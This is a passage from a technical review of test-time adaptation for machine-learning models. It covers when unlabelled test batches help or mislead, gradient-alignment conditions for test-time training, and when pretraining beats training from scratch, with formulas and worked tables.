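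Their motivating case is blood analysis, where measurements differ from patient to patient. A pathologist separates the cell types in each new sample by looking at plots of unlabelled cells. Unlabelled data can therefore correct for a change in the labelling rule, but only if earlier labelled domains have shown which rule goes with which distribution. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) points out that knowing the distribution doesn't help if it varies independently of the labelling rule.

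Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, turn this into two necessary conditions for a batch $S$ to help:

$$I(D;S\mid X)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;D\mid X)>0$$

A test batch can improve predictions only if it provides information about the domain that the image doesn't, and the domain provides information about the label that the image doesn't. If the batch identifies the domain with certainty, a model that uses the batch can predict as well as one that is told the domain.

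Müller and colleagues tested models that receive a batch along with each picture. The extra context didn't help on two standard tests of domain shift, PACS and Office-Home. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single picture was almost always enough to identify the domain. On Office-Home, the batch made the domain easier to identify, but even telling the model the domain didn't improve its classifications.

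The size of the batch matters when each picture gives only a faint clue. Suppose the lighting in each picture points to the right plant 60% of the time, independently of the other pictures and of the label. The classifier takes a majority vote to choose the plant, then applies that plant's rule to the dark line:

| Pictures in the vote | Right plant | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
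| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues show the same effect in handwriting. One character could be a "2" or an "a", depending on the writer. Their model classified it as a "2" when it had two unlabelled characters to adapt to, but correctly classified it as an "a" when it had 50 from the same writer.

The model had learned to use such batches because each training batch came from a single writer. On new writers, average accuracy was 80.1% for an ordinary classifier, 81.1% with BN adaptation, and 85.7% with both BN adaptation and single-writer training batches. A separate method that feeds a summary of the batch into the classifier also scored 85.7%, but only 81.5% when its training batches mixed the writers. Most of the gain therefore depended on learning during training how a writer's other characters help to identify an ambiguous one. CLIP's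 pretraining doesn't group pictures by camera or factory, so giving a frozen CLIP model more pictures from the plant may not close the gap.

### Why corruptions can be different

Müller and colleagues conclude that a batch of test inputs can't help under pure covariate shift, because the correct label for a given picture is the same in every domain. Adaptation still works well on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions are usually classed as covariate shift. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the ideal predictor $p(y\mid x)$. A real network trained on sharp photographs approximates that predictor badly on noisy ones, and adaptation can reduce the approximation error.

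Pretraining on pictures with similar noise can reduce the same error that adaptation reduces, so adaptation should help less on corruptions that the pretraining data covers better. Rusak and colleagues' results with and without pretraining on Instagram pictures fit this prediction, though adaptation still gave a substantial gain.

Information about the current stream, such as which parts have just come down the line, can help a model of any size. Zanella and colleagues found gains on streams with only a few classes, which fits this part of the theory, but nobody has tested whether those gains persist with larger encoders.

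### When a batch misleads

A batch gives only an estimate of the shift, and acting on a bad estimate can do more harm than the shift itself. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, calculate where the balance lies in a simple case. Two equally common classes have feature values centred on $-\mu$ and $+\mu$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a frozen classifier separates them at zero. At test time, all values move by $\delta$. The adapted classifier moves its threshold to the average of $n$ test values. It does better only if the shift is larger than approximately

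$$\delta_c(n)\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the critical shift is about 0.45 for 25 pictures and 0.11 for 400. For smaller shifts, the error in the estimated average does more harm than the shift itself.

If better pretraining makes the features drift less, more shifts should fall below this limit, which would explain why BN adaptation did not improve the Instagram-trained ResNeXt101. The limit is also consistent with Guha Majumdar and Saha's finding that BN adaptation lowered accuracy only on some mild corruptions. Larger batches lower the limit, so the same model could still benefit from adaptation at a plant that collects more pictures first.

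More pictures don't help if two explanations fit the evidence equally well. Suppose the average test value is 1.2. Every value may have moved by 1.2, or the classes may look the same as before while 80% of the parts now belong to the upper class. The table gives the error rates in both cases, with $\mu=2$, $\sigma=1$ and an exact estimate of the average.

| Cause of the new average | Frozen error | Error after moving the threshold |
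|---|---|---|
| All values moved by 1.2 | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| 80% of parts are in the upper class | 2.3% | 17.0% |

In the second case the threshold moves the wrong way. When the upper class becomes more common, the best threshold goes down, not up.

Jhawar and Wang prove that if two equally likely situations produce the same evidence but call for different actions, any rule for choosing between the actions is wrong at least half the time. Better evidence, such as a plot of all the test values, can solve the problem by showing whether the two peaks moved or only changed in height. TransCLIP's large loss of accuracy on batches with few classes is a practical example of the same confusion between a change in class frequencies and a change in appearance.

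### Whether an update points the right way

Test-time training on rotations lowers the rotation loss $\ell_s$ in the hope that the classification loss $\ell_m$ will fall too. Sun and colleagues prove that one small step works if the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions:

$$\langle\nabla\ell_m,\nabla\ell_s\rangle>\epsilon>0$$

They assume that $\ell_m$ is convex, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, and that neither gradient is longer than $G$. With a step of size $\eta=\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$, the classification loss after the update is at most

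$$\ell_m-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell_m,\nabla\ell_s\rangle+\frac{\beta}{2}\eta^2\|\nabla\ell_s\|^2\;<\;\ell_m-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta G^2}.$$

The middle term is the benefit of moving in a helpful direction, and the last term on the left accounts for overshooting. If $\beta$ and $G$ are both 1, halving $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the guaranteed improvement from 0.02 to 0.005.

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so Sun and colleagues tested the idea on 75 test sets of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The correlation between gradient alignment and improvement in test error was 0.93 when they reset the model after each image and 0.89 when they carried the updates forward. Some of this correlation may reflect the severity of the corruption, because the inner product that measures alignment also grows with the length of the gradients, and severe corruption probably produces longer gradients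 and leaves more errors to correct. The plant couldn't use this measure to decide when to adapt, because computing the classification gradient requires labels.

The same condition applies to entropy minimisation, with entropy as the second loss. For a two-class prediction, the gradients agree on average only if the model is right more often than its confidence implies. Better pretraining makes them agree more often if it raises accuracy more than confidence, but it also leaves more images on which the classification gradient is already close to zero. Adaptation should therefore gain fewer percentage points, but it need not remove a smaller share of errors. Rusak and colleagues found this pattern among their more robust networks. A strong model's updates can still point in the wrong direction, as when adaptation greatly increased EfficientNet-L2's error on infographics.

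### When pretraining is a poor starting point

Pretraining can also leave the parameters where a short update can't correct them. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) studies this with in-context learning, in which a model predicts from labelled examples in its input without changing its parameters. The paper's model is a transformer with one simplified layer that learns linear functions of $d$ features. It gets $n$ labelled examples as context and takes one gradient step on $k$ more.

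Let $\alpha=n/d$ and $\gamma=k/d$. When pretraining favours no particular direction and the labels have no noise, the losses after the step are approximately

$$L_{\text{pretrained}}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}-\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^3},\qquad L_{\text{scratch}}=\frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

A loss of 1 corresponds to always predicting zero. The formulas become exact for large $n$ and $d$. With 400 features and 200 context examples, they give:

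| Examples for the gradient step | Loss, pretrained | Loss, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 360 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.37 | 0 |

Pretraining helps when the model has few examples to train on, but starting from zero is better once $\gamma$ exceeds $(\alpha+1)^2/(\alpha+2)$, which is 0.9 here, or 360 examples. A single gradient step can adjust the model's weight matrix in only one direction (a rank-one change), so it can't undo pretrained weights that affect every feature, a problem that a model starting from zero doesn't have.

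This switch happens even when the new task is typical of pretraining, but it happens earlier when the tasks change. If the pretraining tasks never used the features the new task depends on, starting from zero is always better. If they used only the right combination of features, pretraining is always better in the limit of a large model. Broad pretraining makes the worst case less likely, but it can't perfectly match every task.

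Gozeten and colleagues saw the same switch in a full GPT-2 network trained on linear functions, after they changed which features mattered most. That network was not a language model trained on web text, so the result doesn't suggest that the plant should discard CLIP and start again. They also tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. With TTT, 200 context examples gave almost the same accuracy as 1,000 without it, so pretraining and adaptation worked well together on those tables.

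*Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that the error after test-time training (TTT) approaches the unavoidable noise as the number of test-time examples grows. It also reports that a frozen GPT-2 could learn new functions of a familiar kind from its context, but that TTT did better when the kind of function changed.

Training from scratch did not beat adapting a pretrained model in any of the image experiments. In the closest result, Rusak and colleagues found that extra Instagram pictures helped much less once the network could adapt. This agrees with the direction of the theory but doesn't test its threshold, because those networks adapted without labels and started from ImageNet training rather than from scratch.

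The starting point also affects how far adaptation should go. In Wakayama's analysis, which covers small updates to a model with labelled examples, $T$ gradient steps of size $\rho$ apply a fraction $1-(1-\rho\lambda)^T$ of the correction that the examples suggest. Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the updates affect predictions in a given direction. The best fraction is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2/\tau^2},$$

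where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the training targets and $\tau^2$ sets the typical size of the corrections the model needs. With $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the best number of steps is about seven if $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ are equal, two if the noise is four times as large, and 15 if it is a quarter as large.

Better pretraining leaves smaller corrections to make, so adaptation with correct labels should need fewer steps. With pseudo-labels, better pretraining also makes the targets less noisy, which favors taking more steps. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, repeated passes improved the Instagram-trained network at a learning rate that made the plain network worse. Less noise in the pseudo-labels could explain this, but the formula assumes squared error and labelled examples, and nobody has measured how the two variances change as pretraining grows.
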